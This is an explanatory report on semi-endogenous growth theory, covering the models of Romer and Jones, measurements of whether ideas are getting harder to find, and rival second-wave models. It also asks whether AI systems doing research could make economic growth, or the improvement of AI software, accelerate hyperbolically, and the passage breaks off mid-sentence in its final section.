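# Semi-endogenous growth theory and whether automated research would make growth explode

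## How ideas drive growth: the models of Romer and Jones

Semi-endogenous growth theory is an account of why living standards keep rising. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for some 150 years. According to the theory, that growth comes from new ideas found through research, and each further percentage gain in technology takes more research than the last. Growth therefore lasts only while research effort keeps growing. The economist Charles Jones set out the theory in 1995 as a correction to a model that Paul Romer had published in 1990. Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for that line of work.

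In the growth models that economists taught until the 1980s, technology improved at an exogenous rate, one that nothing in the economy could influence. Romer made the rate endogenous, a result of what researchers and firms choose to do. Jones's version is called semi-endogenous because researchers and firms still produce the growth, but its long-run rate depends on how fast the population grows, which the model takes as given.

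Artificial intelligence matters here because it might do research that people do now. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) notes that growth could speed up if machines replaced people in producing ideas. Better technology would then increase research, which would improve technology further. Whether this feedback loop accelerates or fades depends largely on two numbers in the equation for how fast new ideas arrive.

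### Why an idea is unlike a machine

Economists call a good rival when one person's use of it keeps others from using it. A gallon of petrol and an hour of a surgeon's time are both rival. Ideas are non-rival. In *Paul Romer*, Jones (2019) gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, the discovery that water with a little sugar and a few cheap salts, in the right proportions, saves children who would otherwise die of diarrhoea. The recipe does not run short as more parents use it.

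A computer makes one worker more productive, so giving a million workers that benefit takes a million computers. But once someone has written a spreadsheet program, any number of workers can use it. Income per person therefore depends on capital per person and on the *total* stock of ideas.

The replication argument is a more formal version of the same point. A producer uses ideas, A, and rival inputs, X, which include all the workers, buildings and materials. The producer can double output by building a second factory identical to the first and staffing it identically. Nobody has to invent the product again, so doubling X with A unchanged doubles output. If better ideas raise output at all, doubling X and improving A must more than double output. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

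In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) describes a firm that makes disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering on the design of a 20-megabyte drive, and one factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 of them a year. Two factories with 200 workers produce twice as much storage from the same design. If the firm had spent 20,000 hours on the design, it might have developed a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could build. Doubling every input, including engineering, would then have tripled the storage produced.

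Increasing returns are a problem for the textbook model of a competitive market. If drives sold for what it costs to make one more, the revenue would cover only the wages and the interest on the factory. Nothing would be left to pay for the engineers' 10,000 hours, so no firm would fund them. The inventor needs some reward, which in Romer's model is monopoly profit.

### Romer's model

In Romer's model, research firms design new capital goods. A manufacturer buys a design, holds a permanent patent on it, and rents out the resulting machines at a markup over cost. Many manufacturers bid for each design, pushing its price up to the present value of the monopoly profit it will earn. Research firms pay their researchers from the sale of designs. Skilled people can work either in research or in making goods, and they choose whichever pays more, so relative pay determines how many do research.

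Each design also adds to the stock of ideas that every researcher can use for free. The owner of a patented widget can stop others from making it, but cannot stop them from reading the patent and using what they learn in a different invention. Because inventors earn nothing for helping later inventors, the market in Romer's model puts too few people into research.

How fast do new ideas arrive? Economists describe this with an idea production function. A general form, which covers both Romer's model and Jones's, is

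dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the technology level, the stock of useful ideas measured by how much output a given set of inputs yields. L is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ captures duplication. When λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers at one moment doubles the rate of discovery. When λ is below 1, the rate less than doubles because some researchers are solving the same problem. The exponent β captures the difficulty of finding new ideas, measured by how strongly past progress slows further proportional progress.

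Romer's equation is the special case with λ = 1 and β = 0:

dA/dt = δ · L · A

(Romer measured L as human capital, meaning education and training, rather than as a count of heads. Nothing below turns on the difference.) Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, g:

g = δ · L

In Romer's model, growth is proportional to the number of researchers. If one million researchers produce growth of 2 percent a year, two million produce 4 percent a year indefinitely. Over a century, technology grows about sevenfold with the smaller group and more than fiftyfold with the larger. A government could therefore raise the growth rate permanently by drawing more people into research, for instance with a subsidy. Economists call this link between the size of the research force and the growth rate a scale effect.

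All of this depends on the exponent on A being exactly 1. If it is 0.9, the growth rate becomes δL/A^0.1, which shrinks as technology advances. By the time A has risen a thousandfold, the same number of researchers produce half the growth. If the exponent is 1.1, they produce twice the growth. Romer acknowledged that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". He made the assumption because it kept the algebra manageable and because, in 1990, he saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were diminishing.

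### Slower than exponential, exponential, hyperbolic

It helps to look at the exponent by itself. Hold research effort fixed, choose units so that the constants drop out, and the idea production function becomes

dA/dt = A^x

with x = 1 − β. The growth rate is then A^(x−1). Starting from A = 1, the equation has a simple solution for each value of x, and the time that each successive doubling takes shows what kind of growth it is.

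| x | Path of A | Time taken by successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66, 2.34 |
| 1 | e^t | 0.69 every time |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 |

With x below 1, growth is slower than exponential. Technology still rises without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the one before and the growth rate falls towards zero. With x equal to 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time is constant. With x above 1, growth is hyperbolic, or explosive. Each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In the last row that time is 1, so A reaches infinity at t = 1, which is called the singularity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so some limit that the equation leaves out must take over before then.

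A singularity can also be a long way off. If technology is growing at 2 percent a year today, the singularity is 50 years away when x is 2 and 500 years away when x is 1.1.

In double-exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, as in A = e^(e^t). The growth rate rises without limit, but A stays finite at every date, so there is no singularity. Romer's model produces this pattern when the number of researchers grows. Since g = δL, a research force growing at 4 percent a year doubles the growth rate of technology about every 17 years. Romer had assumed a constant population, which hid the problem. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, pointed it out and called the result "explosive", using the word more loosely than in this report.

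### Jones's objection

Research workforces have grown a lot. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, counted the scientists and engineers working in research and development. Their number rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost one million by the late 1980s in the United States, and from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987 in Japan. It also rose strongly in France and Germany.

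If growth were proportional to research effort, American productivity growth should have risen about fivefold, but it did not rise. The usual economy-wide measure of A is total factor productivity, which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. Its growth rate showed no distinct trend in the United States or Germany over the period, and it fell in France and Japan.

Income per person shows the same pattern over a longer period. Jones fitted a constant-growth trend to American output per person using only the years 1880 to 1929, and extended the line to 1987. Those 58 further years included the Depression, a world war and an enormous expansion of organised research, yet the forecast for 1987 was about 5 percent too high. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year before 1929 and 1.75 percent after it.

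These averages are imprecise. For the change in American growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.69 to +1.88 percentage points, so growth could have risen by a fair amount. But a fivefold increase from 2 percent would be a rise of eight points. Ideas also cross borders, so a single country's researchers may be the wrong thing to count. Jones answered that adding up the four countries changes nothing, because research staff rose in every one of them. The remaining defense is to suppose that some unknown drag grew exponentially alongside research and happened to cancel its effect. That is logically possible, but there was no independent reason to believe in such a drag.

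The objection rests on evidence from the twentieth century. Over many thousands of years, however, growth sped up as population rose, as the economist Michael Kremer showed in 1993. That longer record gives little reason to prefer Romer's equation to the one Jones replaced it with, because Kremer found it consistent with both.

### The repair

Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, kept the profit-seeking inventors and the non-rival ideas and changed the exponent. (Other economists later tried to keep β at zero by spreading researchers over an ever larger number of products.) Let β be above zero, so that

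dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

g = δ · L^λ / A^β

More research effort raises the top of the fraction, and accumulated progress raises the bottom. Now look for a balanced growth path, a path on which every quantity grows at a constant rate. For g to stay constant, the top and the bottom must grow equally fast. If research effort grows at rate n, then L^λ grows at rate λn. If technology grows at rate g, then A^β grows at rate βg. Setting the two equal,

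λn = βg

and therefore

g = λn/β = rn

where r = λ/β. This ratio is the returns to research: the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Output per person grows at the same rate g, because A measures how much output given inputs yield.

The economy also converges to this path on its own. If growth exceeds rn, the difficulty term A^β grows faster than the research effort term L^λ, and growth slows. If growth is below rn, the reverse happens and growth speeds up.

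In a hypothetical example, if research effort grows at 4 percent a year, with λ = 0.8 and β = 1.6, then r is 0.5 and technology grows at 2 percent a year, doubling in about 35 years. Over that time research effort quadruples, but because of duplication this speeds up discovery only by a factor of 4^0.8, or about 3. The doubling of technology makes the next percentage gain harder by a factor of 2^1.6, which is also about 3, so growth stays at 2 percent. Producing that growth now takes four times as many researchers, so research productivity, the proportional growth of technology divided by the research effort spent on it, has fallen by three quarters. This equation therefore implies steady growth alongside a rapidly rising number of researchers, the pattern that contradicted Romer's equation.

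In his own papers, Jones mostly writes the idea production function as dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ, often with λ set to 1, so φ is the exponent on A and equals 1 − β. Romer's case is φ = 1. This older notation makes it easier to see that past discoveries do not necessarily hinder research when β is above zero. With β = 0.5, φ is also 0.5, and a larger stock of ideas still helps researchers add to it, but not enough to sustain the same *percentage* gains. Equal absolute gains also become harder only when β is above 1, which makes φ negative.

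### What follows for subsidies and for population

With the same numbers, if a subsidy permanently doubled the share of the workforce in research from 1 percent to 2 percent, growth in Romer's model would rise from 2 percent to 4 percent and stay there. In Jones's model it would jump to about 3.5 percent, then fall to 2.6 percent after 20 years, 2.2 percent after 50, and eventually 2 percent, since n and r would not have changed. The lasting effect is on the level of technology, which would end up 2^0.5 times what it would otherwise have been, or about 41 percent higher. Income would end up about 40 percent higher, slightly less because fewer workers would be making goods. These gains would take decades to arrive in full, so an economist looking at 20 years of data could easily mistake the temporary rise in growth for a permanent one.

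If research effort stops growing, n is zero and so is the long-run growth rate. Researchers keep making discoveries, but the same effort goes into a problem that keeps getting harder. This is the slower-than-exponential case, with x = 1 − β. In the example, growth would fall from 2 percent to 1 percent in about 31 years and to under 0.5 percent in a century. After that century, technology would be at about two and a half times its starting level, compared with more than seven times if research effort had kept growing.

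In the long run, the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population, because the share of people who do research cannot exceed 100 percent. Jones concluded that the long-run growth rate depends only on things that economists usually take as given, including population growth. Each country's growth depends on the research effort of all the countries that share ideas, so Luxembourg benefits from research done elsewhere. Although population growth matters in the long run, by Jones's accounting it contributed only about a fifth of American growth since 1950. The rest came from more schooling, a better allocation of people and resources, and a rising share of the world's people doing research. None of these can keep increasing for ever, so the theory implies that the United States has spent decades growing faster than its long-run rate.

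Schooling makes each researcher more productive, but people have only so many years to spend on it, so it is a limited substitute for adding researchers. If each year of education adds 5 percent to a researcher's output and everyone studies for 20 years, research effort rises once, by a fixed multiple. For education to produce lasting growth, students whose parents had twice the human capital would have to learn twice as much per hour, and Jones saw essentially no evidence that they do.

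The repair also made non-rivalry essential to the theory, though Jones pointed this out only later. With β = 0, a constant number of researchers makes knowledge grow exponentially, so income per person would rise even if knowledge were a rival input that people had to divide among themselves. Romer's equation therefore produces growth without needing his insight that knowledge is non-rival. With β above zero, knowledge grows in the long run only because the number of researchers grows. A stock of knowledge that only keeps pace with population still makes people richer because each of them can use all of it, whereas nobody would gain if they had to divide it.

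Steady exponential growth still needs something that grows in proportion to its own size. Romer assumed that ideas grow this way. Jones relied instead on population growth, which has a physical basis because people, like cells, reproduce in proportion to their number. Machines that do research would change the model, because their number can rise with technology, and L would no longer be determined outside the model.

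The equation also assumes that β stays constant as technology advances. Jones could give no strong reason why it should, and compared research to a diamond mine, where rich veins alternate with poor ones and the diamonds eventually run out. Ideas might be easy to find for a while and then hard, or the other way round. Economists can only determine the size of β, and whether it is constant, by measurement.

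## How much harder ideas are getting to find

Most later work relies on the measurements of β that Bloom, Jones and colleagues made in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They chose outcomes with decades of records, such as transistors per chip or corn yield per acre, and calculated how much research it took to keep each one growing. They defined research productivity as the outcome's growth rate divided by research effort.

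Research effort is harder to measure than growth. Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by the skilled wage, measured as the average earnings of Americans with at least four years of college. The result is the number of such people the money could have hired. Unlike a headcount, it includes spending on laboratories and equipment, and a researcher who earns twice as much counts double. Adjusting spending only for inflation would have overstated the growth in effort, because skilled wages have risen faster than prices.

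### Chips, crops, drugs and firms

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of 35 percent a year with continuous compounding. To measure the research effort behind this growth, Bloom and colleagues added up the research budgets of more than 35 companies. They counted all the research spending of specialists like Intel, but only a share for conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, based on how many of each company's patents concerned semiconductors. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate stayed about the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year. One objection, from the blog Nintil, is that Intel weighs heavily in this result. But when the team measured the chip industry's total factor productivity instead of transistor counts, research productivity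 still fell by 5.6 percent a year.

Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat in the United States roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. If research effort includes only work on better seeds, research productivity for corn fell about 50-fold between 1969 and 2009. Including research on crop protection, such as pesticides, reduces the fall to about 12-fold. Cotton is an exception, as its research productivity rose by 1.3 percent a year on the broader measure. Yields also depend on weather and on how much farmers spend on other inputs, so they are an imperfect measure of ideas.

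For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year. The number showed little trend between 1970 and 2014, while research effort rose ninefold. Approvals per unit of effort fell by a factor of 11 up to 2007, then recovered somewhat, for an overall fall by a factor of 5. A count of drugs gives a minor variation the same weight as a breakthrough, so the team also estimated years of life saved. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006.

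Among companies listed on American stock markets, research productivity fell by about 11 percent a year when measured by sales growth, and by about 4.5 percent a year when measured by growth in sales per employee. This is weaker evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, because a firm can raise its sales by taking customers from a rival.

In the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while total factor productivity growth fell by almost half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1 percent a year. Counting researchers in all rich countries, with or without China and Russia, gives a similar or larger decline, according to Bloom and colleagues' online appendix (2019).

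### From the trend to β and r

The idea production function turns these trends into values of β. Set λ to 1, as Bloom and colleagues did, and research productivity is

g/L = δ / A^β

Each 1 percent rise in technology then lowers research productivity by β percent, so β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology grows. In the whole economy, research productivity fell by 5.1 percent a year while technology grew by about 1.65 percent a year, which gives a β of 3.1. When λ is 1, r is 1/β, or 0.32. For chips, the two rates were 6.8 and 35 percent, which give a β of about 0.2 and an r of about 5.

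| Outcome | Period | Fall in research productivity, % a year | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 6.8 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Chip industry productivity | 1975–2011 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| US farm productivity | 1970–2007 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| Corn yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Wheat yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 0.15 |
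| Listed firms, sales | three decades | 11.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Chips are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, but they also have by far the highest returns to research in the table. Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole. But transistor counts doubled more than 21 times over those 43 years, while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the transistor count. Doubling the number of transistors made the next percentage gain only about 15 percent harder to achieve, whereas doubling technology in the economy as a whole made the next percentage gain more than eight times harder.

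The long-run formula g = rn gives a rough check, though not an independent one, because the values of r come from the same data. If research effort grows at 4 percent a year, an r of 0.32 implies productivity growth of about 1.3 percent. The actual average was higher, but growth was slowing over the period, as expected in an economy that starts above its long-run path. For chips, effort growing at 6.8 percent a year implies growth of 34 percent, close to Moore's law. If effort had grown 0.6 points faster, at 7.4 percent, the implied growth for chips would be 37 percent, while the same increase across the whole economy would have added only 0.2 points to productivity growth.

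Wages are one source of error in these estimates. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less able. If so, the wage for a graduate of constant ability rose faster than the data show, and research effort grew more slowly. Adding one percentage point a year to wage growth lowers β for the economy from 3.1 to 2.5, which puts r at 0.4. Using output per person instead of the wage gives a β of 2.6. For chips, β rounds to 0.2 either way.

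Assuming that λ is 1 has little effect on the estimate of r, the ratio λ/β. When growth is steady, λn = βg, so λ/β equals g/n whatever λ is. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1, but β is also smaller than in the table, by about the same proportion. The trends therefore give a much better estimate of r than of either exponent alone.

An OECD review of the debate describes a dispute over whether research progress should be measured by percentage growth at all. A critic might instead count the transistors added. By that measure chip researchers have become far more productive, since the yearly increase in transistors per chip is now millions of times larger than in 1971, while research effort is only 18 times larger. For corn and the economy as a whole, however, β is above 1, so even equal absolute gains took more and more research. A growth model needs the percentage measure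 in any case, whatever one thinks of the phrase "harder to find", because exponential growth means constant percentage gains.

### More products instead of harder ideas

In the late 1990s, Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and several other economists developed a rival group of models to explain steady growth. Philip Trammell, an economist who has criticised these models, calls them second-wave endogenous growth models. They keep Romer's assumption that constant effort produces constant growth, but apply it to each product separately. When the population grows, more firms enter the market, each with its own product, and researchers spread out across the products.

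Suppose one million researchers are split evenly across 1,000 products, and every product improves by 2 percent a year. If the number of researchers doubles, the number of products doubles too. Each product still has 1,000 researchers and still improves by 2 percent a year. Consumers gain once from the wider choice. If the population keeps growing, variety also keeps growing, which adds a constant amount to the growth rate. Growth never accelerates, and it would continue even if the number of researchers stopped rising. A lasting subsidy to research can permanently raise the growth rate.

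Both this theory and Jones's allow total research effort to rise while growth stays flat, so distinguishing them requires data on single products rather than national totals. In its simple form, the second-wave account implies that a fixed team could have kept Moore's law going, but the effort required rose 18-fold. The pattern was similar for most crops. Bloom and colleagues regarded this as evidence against the second-wave models.

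In *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026, first circulated in 2025) accept the measurements of falling research productivity but reject the conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find across the economy. In their model, every product line eventually runs out of improvements. Film cameras developed from simple boxes into sophisticated single-lens reflex cameras, and then there was little left to improve. The digital camera replaced them and opened up new work on sensors, image processing and software. Anyone who follows a single line will see research productivity fall, as Bloom and colleagues did, even if the economy replaces exhausted lines quickly enough to keep growth constant. The evidence on firms does not settle the matter either, because in the model established firms only refine what they already sell while newcomers bring in the new lines, so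 established firms should look less and less productive.

The model's growth rate has two parts:

g = n/(θ − 1) + g_Q

Here n is population growth, θ measures how easily consumers substitute one product for another, and g_Q is the growth of average quality. The first term comes from rising variety and disappears when the population stops growing, but the second remains. Aghion and colleagues fitted the model to data on American business establishments and found that a fall in population growth from 1 percent to zero would lower long-run growth in income per person only from 2 percent to 1.78 percent. In Jones's model, growth would eventually fall to zero. In the fitted model, a 10 percent subsidy for improving existing products would permanently raise growth by half a percentage point, whereas in Jones's model the boost would fade.

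These results depend on how good a new product is when it first appears. Aghion and colleagues assume that its quality is a fixed fraction of the current average, and that inventing it takes the same amount of labour however advanced technology is. Ideas therefore get harder to find within a product line, but starting a new line does not get harder. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that the model would become semi-endogenous again if new products started at a fixed level of quality instead. Records of corn yields and transistor counts cannot test these assumptions because they track progress within existing lines. A test would have to measure whether the research needed to start each new line, from the first digital camera to the first smartphone, has grown.

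### The trouble with cutting the range of products

Trammell (2025) raises another objection to these models in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*. If growth depends on the number of researchers per product, a country could grow faster just by making fewer products.

If the country with 1,000 products and one million researchers cut its range to 100 products and moved everyone onto those, each product would have 10,000 researchers and improve by 20 percent a year. People value variety, and with θ equal to 5, the tenfold cut would cost them about 44 percent of income. Faster growth would make up that loss in a little over three years, and after ten years the country would be more than three times as rich as it would have been without the cut. It could then cut the range again. Trammell shows that in almost all second-wave models, shrinking the range fast enough produces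 infinite output within any chosen time, however short.

The infinite gain should not be taken literally, because nobody can cut the number of products to almost nothing or retrain a crop scientist overnight. But even under more modest assumptions, *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) estimates that permanently returning variety to early modern levels would be equivalent to a roughly hundredfold increase in consumption. Any government, large firm or charity could have tried some version of this by paying for research on a few products, and it is hard to believe that they all missed an opportunity this large.

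A defender can avoid this problem by assuming, as Young's original model does, that extra researchers on the same product achieve very little. According to Trammell, progress on each product in that model rises roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers, so going from a thousand researchers to a million speeds it up by only about a third. Concentrating everyone on a few products would then be pointless. Aghion and colleagues, who credit Trammell and Jones with pointing out the problem, responded by capping how fast any product can improve. They set the cap high enough that it never affects firms in the market equilibrium, so their business data can't show whether such a cap exists or where it lies.

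*The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* calls the assumption of severely diminishing returns empirically questionable. The assumption is also close to circular, because if more researchers barely speed up work on any product, population growth could hardly have accelerated growth in the first place, which leaves little for the spreading of research to explain. Even so, the trends in chips and crops do not rule it out. Growth could have stayed steady despite 18 times the effort because ideas got harder to find, or because they did not and the additional researchers contributed almost nothing. In the second case, λ and β are both close to zero, and the ratio g/n no longer measures r. Chip companies presumably expected the people they hired to contribute something, though part of that may have been an advantage over competitors.

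### What each account implies for automated research

In semi-endogenous models, growth can become hyperbolic if machines take over enough of research and production. The second-wave models to which Trammell's criticism doesn't apply allow a wider range of outcomes, with growth either slower or faster than hyperbolic.

If there is a limit to how fast any product can improve, no number of automated researchers can exceed it. Trammell finds such a limit fairly plausible, since perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Robots could still build more robots, and better technology would steadily shorten the time this takes. Output would at best grow double-exponentially, so there would be no singularity, and growth might speed up only slowly.

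The alternative is to accept the strange conclusion that economies have wasted most of their research on needless variety, because every entrepreneur needs their own patent or trade secret. Automated researchers could then produce extremely fast growth just by coordinating on a narrow range of products. They would not have to be smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of several generations ago, or be able to build anything. Trammell considers this much less likely. He guesses that most, but not all, of the long fall in research productivity comes from ideas getting harder to find.

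### Red tape, culture and ideas that do not sell

Research productivity may also have fallen for reasons other than ideas becoming harder to find. Patrick Collison, who helped to start the "progress studies" movement, suggested in 2019 that researchers have become much less productive because of growing red tape and perhaps changes in research culture. Some economists have proposed that companies in a larger economy put more effort into defending their profits, which uses up the additional research capacity. Drug companies may increasingly be repeating one another's failed projects. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, argues that good ideas may be as common as ever but harder to sell.

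In the equation, these explanations lower δ over time, whereas Jones's raises the difficulty term A^β. Both make research productivity fall, so a single productivity series cannot distinguish them. Bloom and colleagues estimate β by attributing the whole fall to it. A modest drag would not change the estimates much. If bureaucracy had made American researchers 1 percent less effective every year since 1930, β for the economy would be 2.5 instead of 3.1, and r would be 0.4. For chips, r would rise from about 5 to about 6. To explain the entire decline, red tape and culture would have had to make the average researcher about 41 times less effective, which seems unlikely.

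Comparing fields helps a little in explaining why research productivity fell. Drug companies face far heavier regulation than chip designers do, yet research productivity fell faster for chips, at 6.8 percent a year against 3.5 percent for new drugs. The comparison is rough because the drug figure uses the number of approvals rather than a growth rate. Difficulty in selling ideas might hold back productivity across the economy, but it cannot explain why it takes more people than it used to to fit twice as many transistors on a chip. The partial recovery in drug research after 2007 is harder to explain with a constant β, under which research productivity can only fall as knowledge accumulates. Better-run research or new scientific tools could have caused the recovery, but the approval counts are not enough to tell which.

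## What happens when machines can do the research

Jones's model takes the number of researchers as given. But for most of human history, technology determined how many people there were to have ideas. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) describes a loop in which better technology let the land feed more people, and more people made more discoveries.

### The loop that ran through population

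Kremer assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that population grows when income is above some fixed level and shrinks when income is below it. Better farming then increases the population rather than income per person. He also assumed that a person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are, so twice as many people make twice as many discoveries. Together these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself, which is the hyperbolic case with x = 2.

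The historical record fits this fairly well. About 4 million people were alive in 10,000 BC, and the population was growing by less than 0.005 percent a year. By 1700 there were 610 million people, growing by 0.3 percent a year, and by 1960 there were 3 billion, growing by 2 percent. Overall, population growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people. The early figures are rough guesses from archaeology, but Kremer also found that among societies that had no contact with one another, those with more land, and so more people to begin with, developed technology faster.

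This loop could accelerate even though ideas were getting harder to find. Suppose land accounts for a third of output, which Kremer considered a generous estimate. Doubling technology then supports eight times as many people at the same income. The larger population speeds up discovery by a factor of 8^λ, while the doubled technology makes the next percentage gain harder by a factor of 2^β. Growth accelerates if 3λ is greater than β, so r only has to exceed one third.

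The loop broke because people can't multiply arbitrarily fast. Once technology improved faster than population could grow, income per person rose, and richer people eventually had fewer children. Kremer mentions several possible reasons, including more education and higher wages, which mean parents give up more income when they spend time on children. In 1960 three engineers extrapolated the earlier population trend, presumably as a joke, to an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. World population growth instead peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s.

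Machines that do research could restore the feedback loop between output and ideas. Higher output pays for more computers, and better ideas let each computer do more work. Birth rates have tended to fall as countries get richer, but there is no obvious reason for the number of computers to fall.

### Software that improves itself

The simplest version of the new loop involves only software. Suppose AI systems can do all the research that goes into improving AI software, and they run on a fixed amount of compute, C. Let A be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much a given amount of compute achieves. If A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is

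L = C · A

Substituting this into the idea production function gives

dA/dt = δ · (C · A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Since C is fixed, this is the equation dA/dt = A^x again, with x = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic exactly when x is above 1, which means λ is greater than β, or equivalently that the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. Self-sustaining acceleration of this kind, with hardware and human researchers held fixed, is called a software intelligence explosion.

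When AI does the research, doubling the efficiency of its software doubles the number of researchers, which speeds up discovery by a factor of 2^λ. It also makes the next percentage gain harder by a factor of 2^β, so growth slows only if β is greater than λ. With a fixed number of human researchers, only the second effect exists.

Small differences in β matter a great deal. The table below shows how many times more efficient software becomes if λ is 1 and efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it every year.

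| Years | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 11 | 27 | 217 |
| 4 | 19 | 81 | 38,000 |

When β is 0.8, the first doubling takes about seven months and each later one takes 13 percent less time than the last, so efficiency reaches a singularity after about 4.5 years. When β is 1.25, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last, and progress slows. Even then, the loop raises efficiency 19-fold in four years, compared with about 4.5-fold for a fixed team of human researchers with the same β. After one year, though, the values in the three columns are so close that someone measuring progress could easily mistake one case for another.

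Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this is a model of an efficiency explosion, in which the AI researchers become more numerous but no smarter. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

The equation assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because people can divide a research problem into only so many useful pieces at once. The article still forecasts that automated research will produce an explosion, though probably a later one.

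### Output as a source of researchers

An economy can also get more AI researchers by building more computers. Suppose machines do all the research while people still make all the goods. Output is then proportional to A times the number of workers. If a constant share of output pays for research machines, the number of machines grows in proportion to output. With a fixed workforce, the condition for hyperbolic growth is again that r exceeds 1.

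For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' measurements imply an r of about one third. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that automating research alone would not make growth explode at that value. It would only raise the long-run growth rate. Research effort now grows at n + g instead of n, because better technology pays for more machines, so

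g = r(n + g), and therefore g = rn/(1 − r)

With r at one third, growth rises from n/3 to n/2. If population grows by 1 percent a year, that is an increase from 0.33 to 0.5 percent.

Growth could be much faster for a while before settling at that rate. In a later revision of their paper, Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The chips' total capacity had been doubling about every ten months.

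The r measured for human researchers may also be too low for machines. Human researchers are separate brains that communicate slowly, whereas extra compute can go into one larger system, so λ might be higher. A machine might also consider combinations of ideas too large for a person to keep in mind. As research has expanded, the average ability of researchers has probably fallen, and copying the best AI system would avoid this problem. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that corrects for falling ability and puts r at about three fifths, which is higher but still below 1.

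Automating research doesn't help if good ideas are running out. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) compare research to fishing, in which AI might be a better fisherman but wouldn't change what is in the pond.

Aghion, Jones and Jones describe several ways automation could accelerate growth. In one, machines make all the goods, including more machines, but technology, A, improves at a steady rate that the machines don't affect. Output is A multiplied by the stock of machines. Each improvement in A means more machines are made faster, so growth is double-exponential. If machines do all the research instead, there is a true singularity when β is below 1. This is the same as the r > 1 condition, because this version of the model sets λ to 1.

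A singularity doesn't necessarily require machines to do everything. Let α be the share of goods-producing tasks that machines do, and f the automated share of research tasks. If people and machines can substitute for each other moderately well (an elasticity of substitution of 1), and output is proportional to A for given inputs, the condition is

f · r / (1 − α) > 1

The division by 1 − α comes from investment. Better technology raises output, people invest some of the extra output in more machines, and those machines raise output again. If machines do half the tasks, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output by 2 percent. If half of research is automated as well and β is 0.5, so that r is 2, the left side comes to 2 and growth explodes. With the economy-wide r of 0.32 and fully automated research, growth would explode only if machines did more than 68 percent of the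 work of making goods, including the work they do already. If tasks are complementary, meaning they substitute poorly for one another, partial automation does not produce a singularity.

Aghion, Jones and Jones also consider an AI that first makes itself superintelligent. Even unlimited intelligence would have only a modest direct effect on output if production still required physical work. For output to explode, the AI would have to find ways to improve the physical work too.

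Their last objection concerns incentives. Suppose each invention needs one step by machines and another by people. If machines make inventions arrive ever faster, each new product becomes obsolete sooner and earns its inventor less. In the extreme, nobody would pay for the human step, and innovation would taper off.

### Combining the loops

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine the software loop with the investment loop and add research on chips. Their model has four sectors: goods (Y), software (S), chip technology (H) and general research (A). Each has an automated share, f, the fraction of tasks now done by people that AI takes over. The three kinds of research also have their own returns, r. Growth becomes explosive if

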